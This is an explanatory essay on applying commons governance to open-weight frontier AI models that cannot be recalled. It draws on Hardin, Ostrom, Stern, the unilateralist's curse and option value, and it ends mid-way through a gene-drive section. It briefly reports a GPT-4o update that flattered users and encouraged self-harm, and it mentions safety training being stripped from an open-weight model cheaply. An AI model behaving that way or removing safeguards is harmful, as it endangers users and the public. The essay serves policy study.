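# Can commons governance work for a technology that cannot be recalled once released?

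## Commons governance and irreversible release

In commons governance, the people who depend on a shared resource manage it through rules that they make, monitor and enforce themselves. Fishing villages, herders and irrigation communities have done this for centuries. A commons, in this usage, is the resource, such as a pasture or river, together with its community and its rules.

Some researchers now propose similar commons governance for artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An unusual difficulty is that some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete working copy, and nobody can then collect all the copies. Fishers and farmers have had time to learn from their mistakes because an overfished stock may recover and farmers can rebuild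 a broken canal, but a model's release cannot be undone. Whether commons institutions can govern published models depends on what made those institutions work elsewhere and on what exactly a developer gives up by publishing.

### The tragedy of the commons

The modern debate starts from a pessimistic argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. He borrowed an example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, in which a pasture is open to all and each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. This works for a long time because war, poaching and disease hold down the numbers of people and animals. Once the pasture is full, each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He receives all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin sets at nearly +1. The extra grazing harms the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that harm, so the owner bears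 only a fraction of −1.

If an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and causes a total loss of L, shared equally among n herdsmen, the owner's net gain is 1 − L/n. He benefits from adding the animal as long as L is less than n, but the group as a whole is worse off whenever L is greater than 1. With a hundred herdsmen, any animal that causes a loss between 1 and 100 benefits its owner and harms the group. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so the herd grows until the pasture fails, even if nobody is malicious or ignorant. A herdsman who foresees the ruin and holds back only leaves more grass for the others.

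Hardin wrote that a commons could be sold as private property, or kept public with entry rationed by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He also described pollution as the reverse problem, in which people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out. This case fits AI better than the pasture does. A factory owner discharges his waste because his small share of the harm is less than the price of cleaning it. Air and flowing water cannot readily be fenced, so Hardin concluded that pollution calls for coercive laws, or for taxes that make treatment cheaper than discharge.

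### Ostrom's reply and the eight principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, in which anyone may use a resource and no rules limit the use. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) distinguish the resource from the rights that people hold over it. A common-pool resource is hard to keep users out of, and each use leaves less for others. It may be under open access, or a group, an individual or a government may own it. Ostrom and her colleagues expect much the same result under open access as Hardin did, but they reject his assumption that users cannot escape it by themselves, since users have done so many times.

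Northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia share a grassland but have governed it differently. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional group property and move long distances between seasonal pastures. Russia and China imposed state collectives and permanent settlements, and China later divided pasture among households. About three-quarters of the Russian part has degraded, compared with over a third of the Chinese part and about a tenth of the Mongolian part. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of property rules from other differences between the countries, but it counts against the view that state ownership and private ownership are the only safe choices.

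Thirty years after his original essay, Hardin (1998) wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that his biggest mistake had been leaving out the adjective "unmanaged" before "commons". This was a limited concession, because he still classed every managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, with no separate category for a community that governs itself.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared institutions that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. She found no particular rule that worked everywhere, so she looked for more general features that the durable cases shared. She found eight and called them design principles. One of her cases was the huerta of Valencia, the irrigated farmland around the Spanish city. *Encounters with the moral economy of water* (Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador, 2014), based on fieldwork between 2004 and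 2013, reports that about twenty thousand small farmers there share the River Turia through ten canal communities. Nine of these communities settle their disputes in a common water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, whose members must be farmers who work their own land.

| Design principle | What it requires | In the Valencia huerta |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. | Each canal serves a known area. Some land at the margins has a right to surplus water only. |
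| 2. Rules that fit the place | Limits on use suit local conditions, and burdens match benefits. | Each canal takes a fixed percentage of the river, so a drought shrinks every canal's supply in proportion. |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help to change them. | Each community has its own written ordinances and elects its governing board. |
| 4. Monitoring | The users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and its use. | Each community employs guards, and farmers watch one another as their turns come round. |
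| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of a breach. | The tribunal can rule against a farmer who breaks the ordinances of his canal. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. | The tribunal meets every Thursday at the cathedral door, and its trials are oral. |
| 7. Recognition | The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. | The tribunal has formal legal standing. |
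| 8. Nested layers | In larger systems, small units run their own affairs inside bigger ones. | Farmers belong to canal communities, and the communities' elected heads sit as judges. |

The principles support one another. A farmer waiting for his turn on the canal has every reason to notice if the farmer before him takes too long, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Each canal's share is a fixed proportion of the flow, so nobody needs to renegotiate the shares in a dry year. Trawick and colleagues found conflict so rare that the judges, whose meetings go back over seven hundred years, often have no complaint to hear.

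Valencia is a less clear example of two of the eight principles, graduated sanctions and collective choice. Sanctions escalate more clearly in the Maine lobster fishery, where a harbour's fishers keep outsiders off their traditional grounds. *Capturing the Commons*, a study of that fishery, reports that repeat offenders have their gear secretly destroyed. Many Spanish specialists doubt that Valencia's ordinary irrigators ever had much power to change the rules, and the ordinances have changed very little for centuries.

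*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that had tested the principles and found them well supported. It also proposed splitting three of the principles in two, for instance by separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource, and monitoring of the users from monitoring of the resource's condition. Both distinctions matter for AI. But the evidence comes almost entirely from forests, fisheries, pastures and water, so Paul Stern later revised the list for risky technologies.

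### What a developer loses by publishing

An AI model's weights are the numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers produce them by training the model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send requests to it through a website or their own software. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Such a model is not necessarily open source, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Some providers offer an intermediate arrangement, in which customers can train a hosted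 model further while the weights stay on the provider's computers.

A provider that hosts a model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published later in 2025 and which had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but every existing copy would have kept working.

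*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the powers that a developer has over a hosted model but loses over each downloaded copy. Five matter most here.

The provider of a hosted model can monitor requests for signs of abuse because they pass through its computers. A downloaded copy sends nothing back to the provider. Many users prefer this because it lets an organization such as a hospital or law firm keep its records on site.

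Rate limits let a provider cap how much each customer uses the model, which slows down anyone attempting large-scale fraud. Someone with a copy of the model is limited only by the available computing power.

A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, but it cannot cut off someone who has their own copy of the technology.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A provider who finds a gap in them can repair it once, for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone with a copy can also remove working safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model are therefore weak evidence about a derivative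 model, one that somebody has made by altering, further training or merging it.

A provider can switch off a model it hosts. Once a model has been published for download, websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people get models, can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

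A developer who publishes a model and also hosts it loses the five powers over the published copies but keeps them over the hosted version. Hosting alone does not make a model safe, since people trick hosted models into giving harmful answers, and some have used providers' own training services to weaken safeguards. But a provider can detect such an attack and cut the attacker off, and it loses this ability over the copies it publishes. Theft of a hosted model's weights would have the same effect as publication.

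### Two meanings of an AI commons

Whether a published model is a common-pool resource depends on how hard it is to keep people from using it and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Economists sort goods by these two properties. Food and clothing are private goods, since owners can easily exclude others and what one person eats nobody else can. A theatre is a toll good, since it can turn people away but one more spectator in a half-empty house takes nothing from the rest. Public goods, such as knowledge or national defence, are hard to withhold from anyone, and use does not diminish them. Common-pool resources are also hard to withhold, but use does diminish them, which is why a shared pasture can be overgrazed.

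Like knowledge, published weights are hard to keep from people, and each new download leaves existing copies intact. A hosted model is closer to a theatre, because its operator can turn people away and one user doesn't displace another until the computers are full. The herdsman's calculation in "The Tragedy of the Commons" therefore doesn't apply directly to a published model, since using the model doesn't deplete it. People who speak of an AI commons must mean something else, and they use the term for two quite different things.

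One way to apply commons governance to AI is to treat the model and its ingredients as a shared good. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, divides what goes into AI into data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy, and argues that communities can hold each of them in common. He accepts that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but people have to spend limited time and money collecting, documenting, correcting and storing the data and defending its licence. Computing power is also limited, and one group's use leaves less for others. A shared good of this sort is more at risk from neglect than from overuse. Too few people may contribute to what everyone uses, or a company may restrict access to what others have built. Garrido-Merchán presents commons governance as a third possibility beside the market and the state. Ostrom's principles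 transfer to it fairly easily, because a group that maintains a dataset can define who belongs to it, what members owe and how they vote.

In its other meaning, the commons is people's shared safety from the model's misuse. Nobody can opt out of it, and any one actor can damage it for everyone else. This makes it much closer to a common-pool resource than the model is, and the closest parallel is Hardin's example of pollution. A developer who publishes a model gains users, reputation and perhaps sales, while the harm from misuse falls mostly on strangers, many of them in other countries. For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest.

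The comparison with pollution has limits. Smoke builds up from many chimneys, and one more makes little difference, but a single group with a capable model and no safeguards might do great harm alone. In a later encyclopedia article for Econlib, Hardin wrote that one "nonangel" is enough to spoil a commons, but the ruin he described comes when others see themselves losing out and join in, which serious misuse of AI may not require.

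Developers and governments often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. This is fairer than the herdsman's calculation because it counts the harm to everyone, not only the developer's share. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so the herdsman's problem returns in a new form. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

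The two meanings can conflict. Suppose a cooperative trains a model, gives every member a vote, documents its data well and publishes the weights. Its members have been good stewards of a shared good, but if the model can help make weapons, publishing it has also damaged the shared condition of safety. The people who build and use a model may number a few thousand or a few million, but nearly everyone is exposed to its misuse, including people who have never heard of it. Ostrom's third principle would give a say to most of the people the rules affect, which for safety means a very large electorate.

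### The case against and the case for

The hardest objection to commons governance of published models comes from Ostrom's principles. The resource has no boundary, because a copy works equally well for members and strangers, regardless of the licence. Nobody can monitor its use, because copies run on private machines. Sanctions have little effect, because someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the people who made it. A farmer in Valencia, by contrast, obeys the tribunal partly because he will need water again and will meet his neighbours at the canal. Ostrom and colleagues also observe that people who can identify one another build trust and restraint more readily than strangers do, and downloaders are mostly strangers.

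Last, a community cannot undo a failed release and try again. Self-governing communities learn by trial and error. Ostrom and colleagues explain that this is usually tolerable because, when many groups experiment side by side, any one may fail but a disaster for all of them at once is much less likely. They are less confident about global resources, where, they write, "we have only one globe with which to experiment". Published weights spread worldwide within hours, so one community's failed experiment can reach places with stricter rules, and running separate experiments no longer gives much protection.

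However, one case for commons governance starts with legitimacy and does not depend on controlling every copy. Ostrom and colleagues warn that when outsiders impose rules without consulting the users, the users may end up playing "cops and robbers" with the authorities. Willing compliance matters more if the authorities cannot see what people do with a model, and people comply more willingly with rules they helped make.

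Outsiders who lack local knowledge can miss what makes a system work. In Nepal, researchers compared cropping intensity in 97 irrigation systems owned by farmers and 21 owned by the government. An intensity of 100% means that all the land is in full use for one season. At the tail end of the canals, where water is hardest to get, intensity was 237% in the farmers' systems and 182% in the government's, although the government had built with concrete and steel and the farmers with mud, stone and trees. At Chiregad, one modern system replaced five that farmers had run, and it has never brought water reliably to more than two of the villages. Its engineers had studied the terrain but not the farmers' rules. This evidence is weaker support for the idea that users of AI know how to prevent misuse, since a farmer sees a dry field at once and the victims of a model may live on another continent.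 Still, people outside the large companies do produce useful knowledge about models. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed independent researchers to do safety work on a model near the frontier.

As long as a model stays hosted, one company holds each of the five powers that publication gives away, and can use them over its customers. A company that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a university, or a whole country whose government has fallen out with the company's own. Open weights let people with little money study, adapt and run models, for example in languages that a large company would neglect. Bengio and colleagues count exclusion from AI's benefits as a risk for poorer regions without such access. Anyone who proposes to keep the most capable models hosted therefore needs to answer the question Hardin put to administrators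 about who will watch the watchers.

The objection that a released model cannot be recalled is about control over copies, while the case for commons governance is about who should make the rules and why others would follow them, so both may be sound. Developers still decide what to train and when to publish, websites choose which models to carry, and many users rent computers from companies that can refuse them. The claim that a published model cannot be governed therefore does not follow from the fact that nobody can recall it. There is now some evidence, for instance from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on how much real use depends on these developers, websites and companies, and how easily a determined person can avoid them. The opposite claim, that institutions which have shared out a river for seven centuries will also work for AI, needs testing just as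 much.

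## Paul Stern's extension of Ostrom's principles to risky technologies

Ostrom found her eight principles by comparing commons that had lasted with commons that had failed. That comparison isn't possible for the climate or a new technology because there are too few successes. In *Design principles for global commons* (2011), Paul Stern, a researcher at the US National Research Council, instead listed the conditions that Ostrom's local cases shared, identified which are missing at a global scale, and considered whether each principle could work without them. He concluded that most of the principles apply to both global resources and the risks of emerging technologies, but that the list needs changes and some additions.

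Michael McGinnis and Ostrom had already suggested that lessons from local commons might apply to global ones. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (1996), they argued that the underlying situation is much the same at both scales, and that a global regime which undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. Stern paid more attention to the differences between local and global commons.

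### Six features of a local commons

The table sets out Stern's comparison. The last column applies it to a published frontier model, a case that did not exist when he wrote.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons, such as the climate | Published frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to thousands of square kilometres | The whole planet | Copies spread worldwide within hours |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | A few developers decide on release, but anyone may download |
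| Awareness | Users take the resource on purpose and live from it | Damage is a by-product that most users hardly notice | The developer publishes on purpose, but misuse is a by-product |
| Interests | Those who gain also bear the harm | Much of the harm falls on other places and generations | Most of the harm falls on strangers |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Every culture, legal system and ideology | Developers answer to rival governments |
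| Learning from experience | Good | Limited | Limited, since nobody can recall the copies |

The last row matters most for an irreversible release. Stern considers learning from experience feasible in a local commons because a damaged resource recovers within a human generation, people can understand how it behaves without scientific training, its behavior stays roughly the same, and one community can learn from what happens to another. A village that catches too many fish sees its catch fall, tightens its rules and finds out within some years whether it has done enough. The climate meets none of these conditions. Carbon dioxide drives climate change for at least a thousand years after it is emitted, the science is hard even for specialists, past experience misleads when the system is changing, and we have no other planet to learn from.

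A published model fails the first of these conditions, recovery, but meets the others somewhat better than the climate does. Developers release new models often, so experience with a weaker model can inform the rules for a stronger one. This helps only if dangerous abilities grow gradually, because experience with earlier models is little guide to an ability that appears suddenly. Stern describes the same problem with systems whose behaviour changes.

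Some researchers think Stern was too pessimistic about learning. The P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, a wiki entry on his paper, reproduces a passage in which David Rozas and colleagues (2021) adapt his comparison to digital commons such as Wikipedia and the Firefox browser. They discard the limit on learning because large online communities have developed ways to learn and pass on good practice. This is convincing for maintaining a shared good, since a Wikipedia editor can reverse a bad change and a group that maintains a dataset can correct the next version. It is much less convincing for people's shared safety from misuse, where the error may be a release that nobody can reverse.

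An author for the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, claims more broadly that people regularly cope with major changes through trial and error and arrive at a new equilibrium. This seems true of most past technologies. However, societies survived all the errors in that record, so it cannot show that trial and error is safe for errors of any size.

### Which principles carry over

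Stern rejects outright only the first of the eight principles, which calls for clear boundaries. Nobody can draw a meaningful line around the users of the atmosphere, although governments can treat their own territories as boundaries for enforcement. Nor can anyone draw such a line around the copies of a published model. But few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, so the developers can be identified before they release anything.

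Stern thinks the second principle, that rules should fit local conditions, may apply. The planet has too many local conditions to list, but rules can still fit the persistence of carbon dioxide. Governments usually promise to reach some level of emissions by a target year. Stern mentions a proposal to give them long-term budgets instead, for example over forty years, because total emissions matter more than the rate in any one year. A rule for published models could likewise count what all releases together have made possible, since none of them goes away.

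Stern thinks the other six principles transfer with changes, some of them large. Ostrom wanted most users to have a say in the rules. When billions of people are affected, Stern asks which groups should help to make which rules, and he settles for meaningful participation by the range of interested and affected parties. An earlier report, *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009), gives a reason to want this even in a highly technical field. After the Chernobyl reactor accident, scientists advised sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, to protect their flocks from radioactive grass by keeping them out of the valleys. The farmers knew that the pastures had no fences to contain the sheep, but the scientists did not.

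The monitoring principle needs more change. A farmer watching his neighbour's turn at the canal gains from reporting honestly, but a large polluter, which is best placed to measure its own emissions, gains from understating them. Stern therefore asks for monitors who are independent of the users and accountable to the people affected. He adds that monitoring must cover the whole world, or harmful activities will move to places that aren't monitored. Researchers may also first have to find out what to measure. All of this fits frontier AI closely, since a developer knows its own model best but also profits from a reassuring test result.

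Stern writes that graduated sanctions and low-cost conflict resolution are probably as important globally as locally, but the parties may live under different legal systems or even in different centuries. He is most wary of the two principles that protect local self-rule. A fishing community that makes its own rules has to live with the results, but a company or government may use the same freedom to push its costs onto others. Higher authorities may therefore have to restrict autonomy in some respects while supporting it in others, for instance by supplying knowledge that local groups lack. Where no authority can punish, he sees some promise in reputation, because companies sometimes keep promises that cost them money when customers and investors are watching.

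Stern adds four principles. The first is to invest in science, because people cannot monitor or punish damage they do not understand. The second is to combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, since users tend to interpret uncertain results in whatever way suits them. The third, which he calls iterative risk management, is for institutions to plan for their own revision as knowledge improves. The fourth is to use several types of institution together, such as government regulation, markets and community self-rule. Stern and colleagues had argued for such a mixture in 2009 on the grounds that people skilled at evading rules find it harder to get round several kinds of rule than one.

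That earlier report was also more cautious about applying the principles to risky technologies. It treated them as hypotheses and noted that the theory might need modification, because commons research mostly concerns the depletion of something good, while a risky technology creates a public hazard. Planned revision, one of Stern's additions, can improve the next decision after a mistake, but it does nothing about a release that has already happened. How serious this limitation is depends on what sanctions can achieve, how many actors can make the mistake, and what they could learn by waiting.

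### Sanctions when the resource does not recover

Sanctions work on people who expect to go on needing the group, and a simple repeated game shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a member can break a rule once and gain *g*. The others respond by shutting him out, which costs him *L* in every later period. He cares less about a later loss than about a present one, and he may doubt that the group will last, so each further period counts for only a fraction δ of the one before. His total loss is

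δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL / (1 − δ).

A member who considers only his own advantage will comply as long as

g ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × L.

Suppose he loses 2 per period if excluded and δ is 0.9. The total loss is 9 × 2 = 18, so a one-off gain of up to 18 will not tempt him. Even a mild penalty is a strong deterrent when the relationship is long. If δ falls to 0.5, perhaps because the member is close to bankruptcy and hardly expects to be there next year, the total drops to 2.

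The condition also shows whom sanctions can deter. Publishing a model is public, so a developer who breaks a release rule can expect the others to find out. It may also have much to lose, such as customers, investors or access to computing power. Sanctions are less likely to deter someone who secretly misuses a downloaded copy. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected loss falls from 18 to 1.8. If he needs nothing further from the community, *L* is zero and any gain makes the misuse worthwhile to him.

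So far this is ordinary commons theory, and it gives some support to the idea that a group of developers could hold its members to a rule. But the inequality only describes when a member will comply, not what happens to the resource when he doesn't. Suppose a breach does 5 units of harm to the community in the period it occurs. If the resource recovers by the next period, the total harm is 5. If the damage continues at the same level forever, the total with δ = 0.9 is 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. Excluding an overfishing boat helps the stock recover because the boat stops fishing, but excluding a developer who has published a dangerous model doesn't remove the copies already in circulation, so the total harm is still 50.

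Graduated sanctions in particular lose much of their point when a release is irreversible. A light first penalty makes sense when a first offence does little harm and may have been a mistake, because the group can raise the penalty if the offender repeats it. But an irreversible release may be the only offence that matters. After it, the other members have less reason to carry out a punishment that also hurts them, except to warn the next developer.

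### One release is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, partly for the hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the episode to illustrate a problem that arises whenever any member of a group can act for all of them.

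In a fishery, a rule that nine boats in ten obey will save most of the fish. A model needs only one developer to publish it. If *n* developers decide independently and each has a probability *p* of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten developers and a 5% yearly chance each, again invented figures, this comes to 40% in one year and 79% over three. To keep the three-year figure below 10%, each developer would have to cut its yearly chance to about a third of one per cent.

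By this formula, partial cooperation still greatly reduces the risk. If nine of the ten developers comply perfectly and the tenth goes on as before, the chance over three years falls from 79% to 14%. A commons institution could claim that as a success, but the remaining chance would depend entirely on the one developer outside the institution, over which it has the least influence. The formula also assumes that developers decide independently. If all ten use the same evidence and always reach the same decision, the yearly chance stays near 5%. Competition increases the chance by raising every developer's *p*.

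Bostrom and colleagues' argument goes further because it does not require anyone to be selfish or reckless. Each actor in their model wants what is best for everyone and estimates the value of an action with some random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will mistake the action for a good one about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them does so is about half. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the group, even though nobody is biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, begins from the same comparison, noting that the winner of an auction may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

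Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who add cattle knowing that they damage the pasture, a developer under the unilateralist's curse believes that its release will do good. This makes sanctions less useful than they appear in the repeated game, because a penalty of 18 may not stop someone who thinks that holding back would do the world far more harm. A different way of deciding whether to release could help, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss several.

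Actors can share their evidence and reasoning first, although disagreement often survives full discussion, and the evidence may itself be dangerous to share. They can also require a higher estimate before going ahead, as a careful bidder does. In one version of the model, where the prior value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an actor on its own should go ahead on any positive estimate, while one of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and one of four for an estimate above 1. Actors can also leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. American microbiologists came close to this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced broad agreement on guidelines.

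This last remedy looks much like commons governance, and it raises the question of who belongs to the commons. A vote among those able to act is easy to organize, but it leaves out people who decided earlier that the technology was a bad idea and never built it, which skews the electorate towards enthusiasts. It also leaves out the millions of people the decision will affect. Stern's revised principle of participation would include them, but make the process much larger and slower. If the matter is left to national laws, the curse returns among governments, because when countries disagree, the one with the most favourable opinion is the most likely to allow the action, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. A rule that requires everyone's consent has the opposite fault, since a single pessimist can block something valuable.

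A serious objection to any principle of deferring to the group is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of those with access to the documents presumably disagreed with doing so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay replying to their paper, makes the objection its main theme. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be easier to remember, and that a strong habit of obedience may have held back independent action too much in the past, so the curse partly corrected for it. The objection has less force for models that nobody can recall, because a group that wrongly holds back a good model can usually publish it later, while a developer that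 wrongly publishes a bad one cannot take it back.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have put a value on this asymmetry. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered projects that permanently destroy a natural area while its value is still uncertain, and concluded that an efficient policy will generally involve some restriction. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains their reasoning with the example of an owner who could turn a forest into farmland. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but if he waits, he can find out whether it contains something precious, such as useful genetic material, and clear it later if it does not. The quasi-option value is the gain from being able to decide later, with better information. It arises even for someone who is not averse to risk.

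This example uses invented numbers to show how recall affects a developer's payoffs. A new model has an 80% chance of being safe. Releasing a safe model brings a gain of 10. Releasing a harmful one brings a loss of 5 if the developer can withdraw it, or 100 if nobody can. Waiting means a loss of 3 but reveals whether the model is safe or harmful.

| Choice | Model is safe (80%) | Model is harmful (20%) | Average |
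|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdrawal possible | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| Release now, withdrawal impossible | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 7 | −3 | 5 |

A developer that hosts the model should release it now, since 7 is more than 5. A developer that plans to publish the weights should wait, since 5 is more than −12, even though the model and its chance of being safe are the same in both cases. With these numbers, releasing a hosted model immediately is better than waiting if the developer is more than 40% sure that it is safe. For published weights, the threshold is 97%. Trial and error is therefore a sensible approach for a hosted service but not for publishing weights. Hosting can also serve as a form of waiting, because the developer earns something while it watches what goes wrong, although it won't see what people do with a model after removing its safeguards.

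The example favors waiting by assuming that it reveals whether a model is harmful. The OECD chapter stresses that delay has value only if people learn something from it. Suppose the tests never condemn a safe model but catch only a share *s* of the harmful ones. Waiting and then publishing whatever passes is then worth 5 − 20(1 − s). This is 3 if the tests catch nine in ten harmful models and zero if they catch three in four. Below that, the developer would do better never to publish. The case for waiting therefore also supports Stern's first addition, investment in science.

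Few studies have measured quasi-option value, so how much it matters in practice is uncertain. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In another study, 158 people said what they would pay to improve the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation they implicitly wanted for committing before they could learn more was over 75% of the total they would pay. The result in the AI example depends almost entirely on the assumed loss of 100, and nobody knows the true figure.

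Waiting can also do harm, sometimes irreversibly. According to the OECD chapter, warming and its damage would continue while governments waited for better climate science before committing money. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks who has to wait when an AI developer holds back a model useful for both attack and defence. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, copy the model's abilities through a hosted service or use a foreign equivalent, while a small organization that needs the model for its own protection may have none of these options.

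In Commey's model, each group obtains an adequate substitute after a random time with a constant rate λ, so the chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 39% of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. By then, an earlier release would have helped defenders more, if the restricted model were equally useful to both groups. The result reverses for opportunistic attackers, who have little access to substitutes and would gain almost the full benefit of a release.

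Commey also includes a one-off loss for copies that nobody can recall, and compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release. Each policy comes out best for some inputs, and how often it does depends strongly on the range of inputs considered. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether to publish, but it corrects the simple example in two places. Withholding a model may do more harm than the 3 that the example assigns to waiting, because defenders go without it, and a release does less additional damage if attackers would soon have had the same ability anyway. Neither correction makes a release reversible, but they do mean that someone who argues for waiting has to say who will wait and what anybody will learn in the meantime.

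### Climate change and rules before the act

Stern found most of Ostrom's principles useful for the climate, even though he knew that carbon dioxide lasts for a thousand years. This is a good reason to think that irreversibility alone does not rule out commons governance. However, emissions do their damage by accumulating, so an institution that works imperfectly still helps. If nine in ten emitters comply, they prevent most of the harm, and a sanction that stops the tenth next year still prevents some of the rest.

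Published models differ in how closely they resemble this case, and many add little risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports on tests of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires, which OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and other open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, performed comparably. One more release at that level was rather like one more year of emissions from one more country, and Stern's principles are a reasonable guide to such releases. The first open-weight model to give large numbers of people a seriously dangerous ability would be much more like Austin's rabbits. In that case, the institution has to succeed the first time with every developer capable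 of the release.

Rules that apply before release make this requirement easier to meet. The moratorium on recombinant DNA worked this way, as did the procedures a group of scientific journals adopted to screen papers open to misuse, which Bostrom and colleagues give as another example of an informal convention. A group of developers could require its members to announce planned releases, share their test results and let outsiders check them. If a member skips a test, the group can act before any harm occurs, starting with a small penalty and raising it if necessary. Graduated sanctions and the repeated game then work much as they do in a fishery, because the group can correct the offence. Members can also revise the rules after each round, learning about procedures by trial and error without experimenting with the release itself.

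Such rules bind only developers who have joined, and they need someone with the authority to stop a release when the tests go badly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognized restrictions on publishing the weights of frontier models as one of the strongest safeguards, but it finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

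## Gene drives and community consent before release

The gene drive is probably the closest parallel to a published AI model in another field. It is a piece of engineered DNA that spreads through a wild population by itself, and it may be impossible to remove afterwards. Biologists have tested gene drives in cages but have not released one into the wild, so they have had to work out who may approve or refuse a release before anything irreversible happens. Two projects took that question to the people who would live with the result.

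### How a gene drive spreads

An animal with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. It carries CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When an animal inherits the drive from only one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching place on the other parent's chromosome, and the cell often repairs the gap by copying the drive into it. The animal then has two copies, so nearly all its offspring receive one.

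Let p be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in a population, and c its copying efficiency, meaning how often a cut ends in a new copy of the drive. If animals mate at random, a fraction p² of them inherit two copies and a fraction 2p(1 − p) inherit one. An animal that inherits one copy passes the drive to (1 + c)/2 of its offspring instead of 1/2. If the drive does its carriers no harm, its share in the next generation is

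p' = p² + 2p(1 − p) × (1 + c)/2 = p + c·p(1 − p).

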